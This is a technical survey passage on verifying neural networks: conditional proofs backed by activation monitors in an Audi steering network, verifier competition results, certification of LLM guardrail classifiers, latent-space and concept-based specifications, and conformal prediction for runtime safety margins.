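The monitor must now also check the difference. At the point (0.5, 0.1), both neurons are within their ranges, but n2 − n1 is −0.4, so the monitor raises an alarm. The output there is not dangerous, because n1 − n2 is only 0.4. The alarm means the recorded region does not include this point, so the guarantee does not apply.

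The engineers could avoid this alarm by widening the difference limits by 0.2 on each side. The largest possible n1 − n2 would then be 0.5, and the proof would still succeed. In general, they want a region as large as the proof allows. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) describes the opposite extreme, a monitor that makes the network safe but useless by rejecting every input.

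On the Audi network, Cheng and colleagues found that recording only each neuron's range was often not enough for a meaningful proof. In some cases they also recorded the smallest and largest difference between adjacent neurons in the layer. For 500 neurons, this adds 499 differences to the 500 ranges, and a graphics processor can compute them all with a single instruction. Recording every pair would add 124,750 differences. Recording only adjacent pairs may miss an important relation between neurons that are not adjacent, because the order of neurons in a fully connected layer is arbitrary.

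The 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues describes other shapes for the recorded region. Suppose the training images form two groups, one with neurons n1 and n2 both near 0 and one with both near 0.5. A single box around both groups also includes (0.5, 0), which resembles neither group. A method by Wu, Falcone and Bensalem clusters the points and then draws a box around each cluster. If one box runs from −0.1 to 0.1 for both neurons and the other from 0.4 to 0.6, n1 − n2 is at most 0.2 in either box. The verifier must search two boxes, but both proofs succeed.

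Another monitor in the tutorial reduces false alarms by allowing a few neurons to fall outside their ranges. This is reasonable for detecting unusual images, but a conditional proof is valid only if it covers everything the monitor accepts. In the two-neuron example, a monitor that allows one violation accepts the point (5, 0), which is dangerous and far outside the region that the verifier searched.

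### The Audi case study

The training data came from one segment of the A9 motorway in Germany, with variations in weather and in the car's lane. The last layers of the network used only ReLU and batch normalization, which rescales each value linearly after training. Cheng and colleagues could therefore turn the search into a mixed-integer linear program, a problem with linear constraints in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Each ReLU gets one such variable, which indicates whether it is off (its output is zero) or on (its output equals its input). Given enough time, a solver either finds a dangerous point or proves that none exists.

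A conditional proof shows that the network never suggests steering to the far left when the road bends right. An attempt to prove that it never suggests steering straight on in the same situation failed. The second rule is harder to satisfy because the outputs it forbids are much closer to the correct ones.

The researchers suspect that the proof failed mainly because of a limitation of the network itself. If so, the network might steer straight on for some real images of right bends. But the failed proof does not establish this, because the verifier searches all of R, and a dangerous point there may correspond to no image, like the corner of the square in the two-neuron example. To show that the network is at fault, someone would have to find a real image that triggers the error.

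The case study shows that a conditional proof is possible for a network from industry. Cheng and colleagues do not report how often the monitor would raise an alarm, so it is unclear how much of the time the guarantee would apply on the road. They also do not report the size of the layer, the number of images or the time the solver needed.

For some other conditions, such as traffic in adjacent lanes, they never got as far as the proof because the classifier did little better than chance. They attribute this to the network having discarded the information, an explanation based on information bottleneck theory, which concerns networks that turn a large input into a small output. If two images differ only in whether there is a car in the next lane, and Φ produces the same z for both, no classifier that reads z can distinguish them.

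If z contains no information about the next lane, the network's output Ψ(z) cannot depend on that lane either, so the network suggests the same path whether the lane is free or not. A rule such as "never move into an occupied lane" could then hold only if the network never moved into that lane at all. A failed classifier can therefore be a useful warning about the network, but it does not prove that the information is missing, because the classifier may have been too small or trained on too few images.

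### Errors of the condition classifier

Perfect generalization is unrealistic, so Cheng and colleagues also consider a classifier that makes mistakes. They divide all images into four cases and assign a probability to each. The percentages below are invented for illustration:

| | Road bends right | Road does not bend right |
|---|---|---|
| h outputs 1 | α = 9.8% | β = 1% |
| h outputs 0 | γ = 0.2% | 89% |

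The β cases make the proof harder, because the verifier must also show that these images lead to safe outputs, but they do not weaken the guarantee. In the γ cases, the road bends right but h outputs 0, so the proof does not cover the image. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the guarantee then holds only with probability 1 − γ, here 99.8%, and only if the network's output is safe for any right bends in the training data that h misses.

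This probability can be misleading when the condition is rare. In the table, right bends make up 10% of images and h misses 2% of them. If they made up 1% and h missed half of them, γ would be 0.5% and the guarantee would still hold with probability 99.5%, even though the proof would cover only half of the right bends. The share of right bends that h misses, γ/(α + γ), is more informative.

The probability also applies to each image separately. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a γ of 0.2% leaves an average of 72 images an hour outside the proof. The network may steer correctly on all of them, but the proof does not guarantee it.

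### Misread images inside the region

These misses may not trigger the monitor. In the two-neuron example with only the ranges recorded, suppose h outputs 1 only when n2 is at least 0.1. The verifier can ignore all other points, so the largest value of n1 − n2 it has to consider is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and the proof succeeds. Then an image of a real right bend produces the point (0.6, −0.05). The classifier outputs 0, and the monitor is not triggered because both neurons are within their ranges, but n1 − n2 is 0.65, which is dangerous.

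On the road, this could happen when a wet surface reflects light and hides the lane markings. If Φ turns the image of a right bend into activations typical of a left bend, the network steers left, the classifier detects no right bend, and the monitor detects nothing unusual compared with the training data. All three fail together because they use the same faulty activations. Engineers should therefore not treat γ as an independent chance of failure, since the images that h misses may well be the ones that the network also gets wrong.

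The tutorial by Cheng and colleagues relates this to a general difficulty in monitoring perception, which is that a monitor has no correct answer to compare with during operation. It therefore cannot directly detect when a network misses an object, reports one that does not exist, or gets an object's class or size wrong. The tutorial also notes that most of the methods it covers do not address images that resemble the training data but lead to wrong outputs. One exception sets the limits to exclude activations that came with wrong predictions in training. This helps only where those activations differ from the ones that came with correct predictions.

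To detect the misread bend, a monitor needs information that z does not contain, such as an earlier layer's activations or another sensor's reading. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, prefers monitors that read states with a clear meaning to ones that read "opaque neural activations". Such a monitor is easier to trace back to the rule it enforces, but the agenda acknowledges that the monitor's validity still depends on whether the system translates the physical scene into those states correctly.

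### Later work on conditions and assumptions

Since 2020, researchers have extended several parts of this method, including the condition. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) introduces "specification networks", which are trained to represent properties that nobody can write as simple constraints. It also defines a logical language for rules that involve these networks and reduces checking the rules to ordinary network verification.

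*Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024) uses a model trained on both images and text to interpret the activations. As in the Audi study, the verifier then needs to analyse only the last part of the vision network. The proof is sound only if the method reads concepts from the activations correctly, so a misreading has the same effect as a miss by h.

Other work places the assumption on the network's output rather than on its internal values. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) separates the controller and the vehicle's dynamics from the camera and the perception network. Established tools can analyse the controller and dynamics, and prove that they satisfy a property P if the camera and perception network satisfy an assumption A. The resulting proof concerns the car's behaviour, whereas the Audi proof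 covers only the network's suggestion.

A proof may depend on several assumptions, and a monitor may only be able to estimate whether each one holds. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, first state which combination of assumptions is sufficient for safety. They then build a monitor for each assumption to estimate the probability that the assumption holds, and combine the estimates. For example, if a proof needs two independent assumptions with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.9, both hold with probability 0.855. In two case studies, the combined estimates matched the observed frequencies better than the individual monitors' estimates did, and they predicted safety violations.

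When a harmless image raises an alarm, engineers have a reason to add it to the training data. Doing so enlarges the region or changes the network, so the old proof no longer applies. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) reduces the work of a new proof by reusing the limits that the old one established for each layer. If the larger set of inputs still produces activations within the old limits at some layer, and the layers after it have not changed, the rest of the old proof remains valid. In tests with networks for a one-tenth-scale vehicle, such updates always took less than a tenth of the original verification time. The researchers verified only the layers after the convolutional ones, which process the image, largely because the tools of the time could not handle more.

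### How far exact verification scales

An exact verifier always determines whether a property holds, given enough time and memory. *Learning to Split* (2025) attributes the exponential worst case to the problem being NP-complete for networks built from functions such as ReLU. If a neuron's input has the same sign throughout the region, its ReLU is always on or always off, and the verifier can treat it as linear. If the sign can change, the verifier may have to examine the on and off cases separately. Twenty such neurons give up to about a million combinations, and 50 give up to about a quadrillion.

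To avoid most of this work, verifiers first compute outer limits for the values in each layer. Boxes are the simplest way, but they lose the relations between neurons. Many tools therefore use zonotopes, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes as all the points reachable from a centre by moving along fixed directions, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. In a zonotope with centre (0.25, 0.25) and directions (0.25, 0.25) and (0.1, −0.1), each neuron can again range from −0.1 to 0.6, but n1 − n2 is never more than 0.2.

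If these limits are tight enough, the proof does not need to be split into cases. A tool that relies on them alone is sound but incomplete: its proofs are correct, but it may fail to prove a true property. According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), verifiers for large networks usually have this limitation.

An annual competition tracks what the tools can do. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. The table shows its results on six of the benchmarks:

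| Networks | Parameters | Region to cover | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Ranges of five flight measurements | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Boxes in a 30-dimensional representation space | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Indoor object recognition | 466,000 to 7.4 million | Tiny camera movements, such as 0.01 mm | 99 of 100 |
| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | Small changes to the pixels | 177 of 200 |
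| Image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | Changes to between one and all 150,528 input values | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changes of up to 1/255 in each input value | 123 of 200 |

Verification of the aircraft networks has become much faster. *Run-Time Safety Monitoring of Neural-Network-Enabled Dynamical Systems* (2021) noted that some of their properties took more than 100 hours to check. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled every problem under a time limit of 116 seconds, and the winner took about two seconds on many of them.

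The number of parameters doesn't reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet the winner settled all of the VGG16 problems and only 62% of the transformer problems. Transformers contain more kinds of nonlinear functions, which are harder to bound than ReLU. The size of the region also matters, because most neurons keep the same sign throughout a small region. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark that rewrites networks so that fewer neurons keep the same sign, which makes the networks harder to verify without changing their outputs.

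These results do not carry over directly to recorded regions, because a region that covers every training image from a motorway is much wider than a set of tiny changes to one image. The sentence classifiers are the closest comparison, since each box encloses the representations of many versions of a sentence. These networks have a single hidden layer of 128 neurons, and the winner settled every problem within the 20-second limit. But in 662 of the 1,080 boxes, it found a point that the network classifies wrongly. Some of these points may not correspond to any sentence, and boxes caused the same difficulty in the Audi study.

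Faster verifiers could let engineers cut the network at an earlier layer, where the activations might still contain information that late layers lose, such as whether there is a car in the next lane. However, early layers usually have many more neurons, and an earlier cut leaves more layers to verify. The 2026 benchmark descriptions include no large vision network with a region recorded at an early layer, so it is unclear how far back the cut could move.

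Exact methods can run out of time even when the input changes only slightly. Ladner and colleagues describe a test of six image classifiers trained to be easier to verify. With 1,000 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 problems (5%), and on 14% of the problems for one network.

Such proofs are further off for language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) computes guaranteed bounds on attention in the first two layers of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. Attention determines how much each word influences another. Computing the bounds for the first layer took about a second per text sample. The bounds cover small changes around five samples and describe attention within those layers, not the text the model produces.

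A conditional proof also assumes that the verifier itself is correct. In the competition's main track, the organisers counted one answer from α,β-CROWN as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and none from Vibecheck, which came second with 3,108 problems settled. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. For most problems nobody knows the right answer in advance, so a false proof can be detected only if another tool finds a counterexample. ACT, which finished tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 problems in a transformer benchmark, but the benchmark's designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, so the benchmark is a weak test of whether those proofs are right.

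Rounding can also cause errors. Many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but a network in a car computes with limited precision, so an output very close to the danger limit may fall on the wrong side of it. Engineers can allow for this by proving the property over a slightly larger region than the monitor accepts and by requiring outputs to stay some distance from the limit. The verifiers themselves can also contain errors, so Ladner and colleagues aim in the long term to require every tool to produce a proof for each property it reports as verified.

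## Concepts and harms as regions of representation space

The Audi study used the recorded region only as an assumption. Its rule came from people's labels for right-hand bends and engineers' inequalities for dangerous steering. Other researchers use a region as the specification. They run examples of harmful text through a network, draw a shape around the resulting activations and treat every point inside as harmful. A proof can then show that the network gives the right answer throughout the shape, but not that the shape matches what people mean by "harmful".

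### The worst case for a linear layer

Kezins and colleagues use this approach on guardrail classifiers, which screen the text that enters or leaves a language model. In each of their classifiers, a transformer turns the text into a list of activations a₁, …, a_d, and a final layer turns the activations into a score between 0 and 1:

z = w₁a₁ + … + w_d a_d + b and score = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here z is a single number rather than a whole latent representation. The classifier flags the text as harmful if the score is above a threshold τ.

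Suppose the region is a box, in which each activation aᵢ lies between a lower bound lᵢ and an upper bound uᵢ. The lowest value of z anywhere in the box is

z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

The proof is short:

1. The score rises whenever z rises, so the lowest score occurs where z is lowest.
2. Each term wᵢaᵢ depends on only one activation, and in a box each activation can take any value in its range regardless of the others. The terms can therefore reach their smallest values all at once.
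3. If wᵢ is positive or zero, its term is smallest at lᵢ. If wᵢ is negative, its term is smallest at uᵢ. Together these values give one corner of the box, where z equals z_min.

If the score at this corner is above τ, so is the score at every other point in the box, and the formula certifies the box. Otherwise the corner is a counterexample. The calculation takes one pass through the list of activations, so it doesn't need the case splitting that verifiers use for ReLU networks.

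For example, let w = (2, −1), b = −0.5 and τ = 0.5, which corresponds to z = 0. If a₁ is between 0.5 and 1 and a₂ is between 0 and 0.4, z_min is 2 × 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.1. The lowest score is about 0.52, so the box passes. Raising the upper bound on a₂ from 0.4 to 0.6 lowers z_min to −0.1, and the point (0.5, 0.6) is then a counterexample with a score of about 0.48. The larger box fails because a single point below the threshold is enough, even though less than 1% of its points score that low.

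The calculation is this simple because it leaves out the transformer. It covers only what the last layer does with activations inside the box, and does not show that the transformer will map a new harmful prompt into the box.

### Three classifiers and 10,000 examples

Kezins and colleagues trained three research classifiers, based on BERT and GPT-2, two older and smaller language models, and on Llama-3.1-8B, which has eight billion parameters. They estimate that reproducing all the experiments takes about four hours of GPU time. They defined the harmful regions using 10,000 toxic examples from *ToxiGen* (2022), a dataset of machine-generated statements about minority groups.

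They built the regions in three ways. The first rotates the axes to follow the main directions in which the points vary, then draws a single box around all the examples. The rotation makes the box tighter, and it adds no error because rotating the weights in the same way leaves every score unchanged. The second groups nearby points into clusters and draws a box around each. The third fits one or more bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions to the points and calculates how much of their total probability lies above the threshold.

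They also tested two thresholds for each classifier. The "optimal" threshold gives the best balance between detecting harmful examples and avoiding false alarms on a test set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. The "pessimistic" threshold is the lowest score among the 100 harmful examples, so the classifier misses none of them.

Neither box method produced a certificate for any classifier at either threshold. The table shows the results at the optimal threshold, including the share of probability that the Gaussian method certified:

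| Classifier | Test accuracy | Optimal threshold | Lowest score among the 10,000 examples | Harmful test examples caught | Gaussian share certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90% | 0.48 | 0.070 | 86 of 100 | 55% |
| GPT-2 | 80% | 0.37 | 0.002 | 85 of 100 | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.5% | 0.80 | 0.003 | 100 of 100 | 80% |

Kezins and colleagues conclude that all three classifiers have "safety holes" that good test results conceal.

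### Why the boxes failed

The table's fourth column already explains why the single boxes fail. Each box contains all 10,000 examples, and z_min can't be higher than the z of any point inside, so a box must fail if even one example scores below the threshold. Kezins and colleagues present the low scores as confirmation that the holes are real and not just a result of drawing the boxes too large. The misses are real, but running the classifier on the examples is enough to find them, and the proof adds no further evidence of a hole.

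Such misses were also likely at the pessimistic threshold. If the 100 harmful test examples are a random sample, any other example has a 1 in 101 chance of scoring below all of them, so the expected number of misses among the remaining 9,900 is about 98.

Some of the misses may come from doubtful labels. In one of the low-scoring exchanges that Kezins and colleagues print, a prompt listing insulting stereotypes about women gets a harmless reply about news articles from Philadelphia. People could reasonably disagree about whether the exchange as a whole is harmful. When human raters checked 792 statements for *ToxiGen*, they found about 4% of the machine-generated ones ambiguous. If the same share applied to the 10,000 examples, about 400 would be ambiguous, and a single low-scoring one would make a box fail.

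A more informative test would remove the known misses and redraw the boxes, but the boxes might still fail because of their shape. The worst corner of a box combines the least favourable value of every activation, so it becomes more extreme as the number of activations grows. Suppose all the weights have the same size and the activations vary independently and uniformly across their ranges. At the worst corner, z is then 2.4 standard deviations below its average with two activations, and 111 below with the 4,096 activations of Llama-3.1-8B. Real text is unlikely to come anywhere near the latter.

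Using several smaller boxes might avoid both problems, since the clustering leaves out isolated points. But Kezins and colleagues report only one verdict for each set of boxes, so their results don't show how many individual boxes failed or why.

The boxes also left out many of the harmful examples they were meant to contain. In a separate test, the researchers built regions from 9,900 examples and checked how many of the remaining 100 fell inside. For Llama, the most accurate classifier, the single box captured 23%, and multiple boxes never captured more than 28%. A certificate for the single box would therefore not have covered 77% of the new harmful examples, even though they came from the same dataset.

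The number of dimensions explains much of this, although the researchers attribute it to Llama spreading its representations of harm over a wide area. In any one dimension, a new example has a 2 in 9,901 chance of falling outside the range of 9,900 earlier ones. If the dimensions are independent, the chance of falling inside the range in all 4,096 is about 44%. With 768 dimensions, as in the smallest version of GPT-2, the chance is 86%, close to the 83% that the researchers measured for GPT-2.

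A runtime check on the recorded region does not solve this. In the Audi car, an image outside the region is a reason for an alarm. But most harmless text should fall outside a region of harmful text, so the check can't distinguish harmless text from harmful text that the region leaves out.

### What the Gaussian percentages measure

The Gaussian method gives almost no weight to the extreme corners. If the activations follow a Gaussian distribution, so does z, because it is a weighted sum of them. In the two-activation example, suppose harmful text produces independent activations with means of 0.75 and 0.2 and standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.3. Then z has a mean of 1.5 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.8 and a variance of 4 × 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.25, which gives a standard deviation of 0.5. The threshold z = 0 is 1.6 standard deviations below the mean, so about 94.5% of the distribution lies above it. With several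 Gaussians, the certified share is the weighted average of their individual shares.

This calculation is exact for the fitted distribution, but real harmful text may be distributed differently. In the table above, the certified shares are considerably lower than the detection rates on test examples. BERT caught 86 of the 100 harmful test examples but has a certified share of 55%, while Llama caught all 100 and has a share of 80%. For Llama, the researchers had to use Gaussians that ignore correlations between activations, because modeling them requires far more examples than there are dimensions.

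At the pessimistic threshold, BERT's certified share rises to 100% and GPT-2's to 98%. Llama's stays at 80% because its two thresholds are the same. The classifier can still miss examples when the certified share rounds to 100%, since at least one of the 10,000 examples scored 0.070 with BERT, well below its pessimistic threshold of 0.13. The published precision and recall also imply that BERT wrongly flags 59 of the 100 harmless test examples at this threshold, up from 6 at the optimal one.

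The percentages can still be useful for comparing thresholds. BERT's modelled scores cluster near 0.48, so changing the threshold changes its percentage a lot. But a direct count on fresh examples requires fewer assumptions to estimate how often a classifier misses harmful text.

### From a counterexample back to text

When a verifier finds a dangerous point in a region, engineers want to see the input that produces it. Kezins and colleagues could not provide this input. They describe turning such a point back into text as "fundamentally impossible" because a single list of numbers has to represent the whole prompt.

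This is too strong as a general claim about language models. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) studies transformers that read text from left to right, as GPT-2 and Llama do. It proves that, with probability one over the random starting weights, two different prompts never produce exactly the same activations at the last position. The proof assumes smooth activation functions and standard training. The paper also reports billions of comparisons on six models, which found no two prompts with the same activations. In principle, then, the last position's activations identify the prompt.

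The algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues needs the activations at every position to recover a prompt. It tries each word in the vocabulary as the first word until the activations match, keeps that word and moves on to the second. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also starts from the activations at all positions. A counterexample from a guardrail classifier gives only the activations at the last position, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work.

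Even a perfect method would probably not help with the worst corner of a box. A box contains infinitely many points, but there are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so almost none of the points correspond to any text. The proof does not settle whether some untried harmful prompt lands in the low-scoring part of the region, which is what matters in practice. Without the text, developers cannot judge whether a counterexample is harmful or add it to the training data, though attackers can't easily use it either.

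### Smaller regions around sentences

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this mismatch between points and sentences the "embedding gap". They draw a small box around each sentence and a set of its variations, rather than around a whole category of text. The classifiers they verify are filters that recognise either medical questions or questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. Kezins and colleagues, who share an author with this study, adapted their rotated boxes from the same line of work.

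In one comparison on medical questions, the verifier α,β-CROWN proved that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere inside 88% of the small boxes. Smaller regions are easier to verify, but they contain fewer sentences that the researchers have not already seen. Casadio and colleagues found that boxes based on rewritten sentences did better on both counts than regions of a fixed size around each sentence.

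The quality of such a box depends on the sentences used to build it. In one case, a language model rephrased a user's question about whether the chatbot was human as a question about enjoying conversation, which was no longer about the chatbot. Two people checked samples of these rephrasings. For the questions about talking to a machine, they judged the label wrong in 20% and 24% of cases, and across all the samples they often disagreed about which sentences had the wrong label.

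A box can therefore pass verification and still contain text from the wrong category. A harmless sentence in a box meant only for dangerous requests causes a false alarm, while a dangerous sentence in a box meant only for safe requests gets past the filter with an apparent proof that it is safe. This is why Casadio and colleagues recommend verifying only the categories that a filter must catch, and reporting how often text from other categories falls into the verified regions.

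### Regions from a latent variable model

Images make some of this easier, because a trained generator can turn many latent points back into pictures. Hanspal and Lomuscio use a latent variable model, which consists of an encoder that maps images to points and a decoder that maps points to images. They build the encoder from the early layers of the classifier they want to verify, followed by a small additional layer that a program can invert exactly. They then define three kinds of region:

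- A segment joins the points of two images, such as the same object in two poses.
- An axis varies one coordinate that training has tied to a particular attribute, such as the angle of view or whether a face has glasses.
- A box allows small changes in every coordinate around one image's point.

The verifier checks a region by passing it backwards through the additional layer and then forwards through the classifier's remaining layers, so it does not have to analyse the decoder or the early layers. Earlier methods put the decoder in front of the classifier and verified both together, which becomes harder as the decoder improves.

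The new method did much better than the older approach in a test with a small face classifier, which should give the same answer as a head flips from one side to the other. With the most detailed decoder in front of the classifier, the older approach proved none of 100 segments safe and ran out of time on 58. The new method reached a result on all 100, taking less than three seconds on average, and proved between 88 and 99 safe depending on where the researchers split the network. Boxes were much harder to prove safe than segments. For one type of model with 32 coordinates, the researchers could prove fewer than 10% of boxes safe, and only for changes of at most 0.01 in each coordinate.

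The decoder also makes counterexamples visible. The first picture it produced was a real counterexample for the classifier in 34% of cases for faces, 70% for clothing and 85% for traffic signs. A short search near the pictures that failed raised these figures to 100%, 96% and 92%.

These proofs cover only the latent region, which may not contain every intended change. For example, images of an object in intermediate poses may not lie exactly on the segment between two of its views. Hanspal and Lomuscio measured the distances from such images to the segment and found them small for most queries, but the proof doesn't cover points off the segment.

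They also raise the concern that the classifier's own early layers help define the specification. They respond that these layers can be treated as an independent encoder, like the one in the older approach, and that if the layers map two versions of an image to the same point, the classifier must give both the same answer. This is a good argument when the answer should stay the same. But if the early layers map two different traffic signs to the same point, the classifier will also give both signs the same answer, and a proof of consistency can't reveal the mistake.

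### Concepts in words

*Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* defines concepts in words. Its specification language, Con_spec, can express rules such as "if the network predicts truck, then wheels are more strongly present than ears". Such a rule tests whether the network's prediction has a sensible basis.

The researchers represent "wheels" as a direction in the representation space of CLIP, a model trained to place images and matching captions close together in that space. They find the direction by averaging CLIP's activations for several captions that mention wheels. The strength of the concept in an image is the cosine of the angle between this direction and the image's vector. If the image's vector is (3, 4), "wheels" is (0, 1) and "ears" is (1, 0), the strengths are 4/5 for "wheels" and 3/5 for "ears".

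The network under test is a ResNet18 image classifier with its own representation space, so the researchers fit an affine map, a matrix multiplication plus a constant, from its activations to CLIP's. Comparing two concepts then becomes a linear condition, because both cosines are divided by the same length, which cancels out. The classifier's last layer is also linear. The formula for a guardrail classifier's worst corner would be enough if there were no condition that the network predicts a truck, but adding that condition requires solving a linear program, which took at most a few seconds.

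The study used a dataset with ten classes and 18 labelled attributes. A concept counted as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images had it. Each rule required a relevant concept to be stronger than an irrelevant one. Of the 522 rules, 72 were for trucks. On test images, most of the truck and car rules held with high probability, except those involving the concept "text".

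Proofs over regions were much harder to obtain. The researchers attempted them only for rules that held on more than 95% of training images, and compared three kinds of box:

- boxes around all images that the network assigned to a class
- boxes around only the images that it classified correctly
- smaller boxes around groups of images that activated the network's neurons in similar patterns

The violations shrank as the boxes became tighter. A few of the smallest boxes satisfied every rule, but each contained only one image. The study concludes that the properties hold only in small regions, and that many violations come from points in the boxes that resemble no real image.

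The map between the two spaces is another weak point. On test data, it explained about 79% of the variation in CLIP's activations. ResNet18 mistook one plane for a ship, while CLIP recognised it correctly. When the researchers mapped ResNet18's activations into CLIP's space, they also got "ship". Concepts read from a classifier's activations can therefore be wrong on the same images as the classifier, as with the misread right bend in the Audi example.

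A follow-up study, *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025), replaces formal proof with statistics. It records which concepts tend to be strong when a network is right and which tend to be strong when it is wrong, then compares new inputs with both profiles during operation. This method no longer provides a guarantee for every point in a region, but its profiles come from real images and exclude the corners of a box that contain no data.

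Tools for proofs over internal values are also improving. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), a standard language for describing verification problems, adds access to hidden layers and allows several networks in one problem. Engineers could use it to state a rule that involves both a classifier and a concept network, then give the same problem to different verifiers. It makes these specifications more precise, but it doesn't make the regions they describe match the intended concept any better.

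### Activations or named states

In all these methods, an engineer looking at a point in the region sees only a list of numbers. The research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes using states with a clear meaning rather than activations. The network would first produce an explicit description of the scene, such as "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead, moving left", and engineers would write their rules about these named states.

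Named states make the rules much easier to write and check. An engineer can write "If a pedestrian is within 27 metres, brake" without defining a box in a 500-dimensional space, and can compare "12 metres ahead" with a recording of the scene. Engineers can also test perception separately from the rules that use its results. If they replace the network, they may not have to repeat every proof, as long as the new network meets the same requirements.

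The agenda acknowledges that the difficulty moves to the step that produces the description, which may leave out a pedestrian or state an uncertain observation as fact. If the network is only 60% sure that the object ahead is a pedestrian, a description that lists only "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian" hides that uncertainty from the monitor.

To reduce such errors, the agenda proposes that each description include its uncertainty, the evidence behind it and the conditions under which it is reliable. The perception component should also be able to report "unknown". Where nobody can prove that a description matches the physical scene, engineers would have to rely on tests. The agenda reports no experiment comparing this approach with monitors that read activations. It supports the approach mainly by arguing that named states are easier to inspect.

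The two approaches are compatible. The agenda does not rule out verifying neural networks directly, and it lists small guardrail models among the realistic places to start. An internal monitor could also detect unusual activations in the network that produces the description, while a second monitor checks the description itself against rules.

Named states are most useful when engineers can check them independently, for example by using lidar to confirm that something is 12 metres ahead. Harmful text has no comparable measurement. Its named states might include whether a request asks for instructions or which group a statement insults, and engineers would probably need a trained classifier for each. The training examples would then define "instructions" and "insult", much as the 10,000 toxic examples defined "harmful" for the boxes.

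## Statistical guarantees from calibration data

The error in a network's distance estimate depends on the scene in front of the camera, so a proof over a region of activations can't show how large it is. But engineers can measure the error on recorded drives for which they know the true distances. Conformal prediction, which Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer set out in a 2005 book, turns these measurements into a safety margin that is large enough to cover the error with a chosen probability.

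### From held-out errors to a margin

Engineers first set aside n runs that they did not use for training. If the monitor must not be too optimistic, the method works as follows:

1. In each held-out run, pick a moment at random and compare the estimated robustness value (how far the run is from breaking the rule) with the true one. The score is the amount of the overestimate, or zero if the estimate was too low.
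2. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest.
3. Choose an acceptable probability of error α and take the score at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the margin C.
4. During operation, subtract C from each new estimate. If the result is positive, the monitor certifies that the system satisfies the rule. Otherwise it reports that it is uncertain, which engineers can treat as an alarm.

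With 1,000 runs and α = 0.1, the rank is 1,001 × 0.9 = 900.9, which rounds up to 901. Suppose the 901st smallest score is 0.7 m. An estimate of 1.5 m then gives a lower bound of 0.8 m and a certificate, while an estimate of 0.5 m gives −0.2 m and no certificate.

This works because, if nothing sets the new run apart from the 1,000 runs with known scores, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 positions when all the scores are sorted. The margin is large enough if the score takes one of the first 901 positions, which has probability 901/1,001, or just over 90%. The argument doesn't depend on how the network works or how its errors are distributed. A poor network gets a larger margin and fewer certificates, but the guarantee is the same.

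The rank can't be higher than n, so a stricter guarantee needs more runs. Engineers need at least 9 runs for a 90% guarantee, 99 for 99% and 999 for 99.9%. With exactly this many runs, the margin is the largest error in the calibration data.

The 90% is an average over both future runs and the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. A set that happens to contain few large errors gives a margin that is too small. With 1,000 independent runs, the true probability for a given set is usually within two percentage points of 90%, but with 30 runs it can easily be five points off.

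### Exchangeability

The argument about positions requires the runs to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the calibration runs and the new run is equally likely. Independent runs under the same conditions are exchangeable. If engineers calibrate in summer and the car then drives in winter, the new run is more likely than the others to have the largest error, and the guarantee no longer applies. The guarantee also fails if engineers retrain the network after calibration, because the old scores came from a different network.

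Engineers usually take one score per run because images from the same drive resemble each other much more than they resemble images from another drive. A thousand images from one foggy drive therefore cannot replace data from separate runs.

Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, give the example of several test snippets from one driving scene. The snippets are related, but each is individually exchangeable with calibration snippets from other scenes. The guarantee therefore covers each snippet, although failures may cluster. Clustering matters little to a driver who will have at most one near-collision, but it matters more to the operator of a large fleet, where one foggy morning could make many warnings fail together.

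### Predicting the rest of a run

Lindemann, Qin and colleagues used conformal prediction to warn of future violations of temporal-logic rules (*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, 2022). A network predicts how the run will continue, and the monitor computes the robustness value of the predicted run. In their "direct" method, the score is the difference between this value and the robustness value of the actual run.

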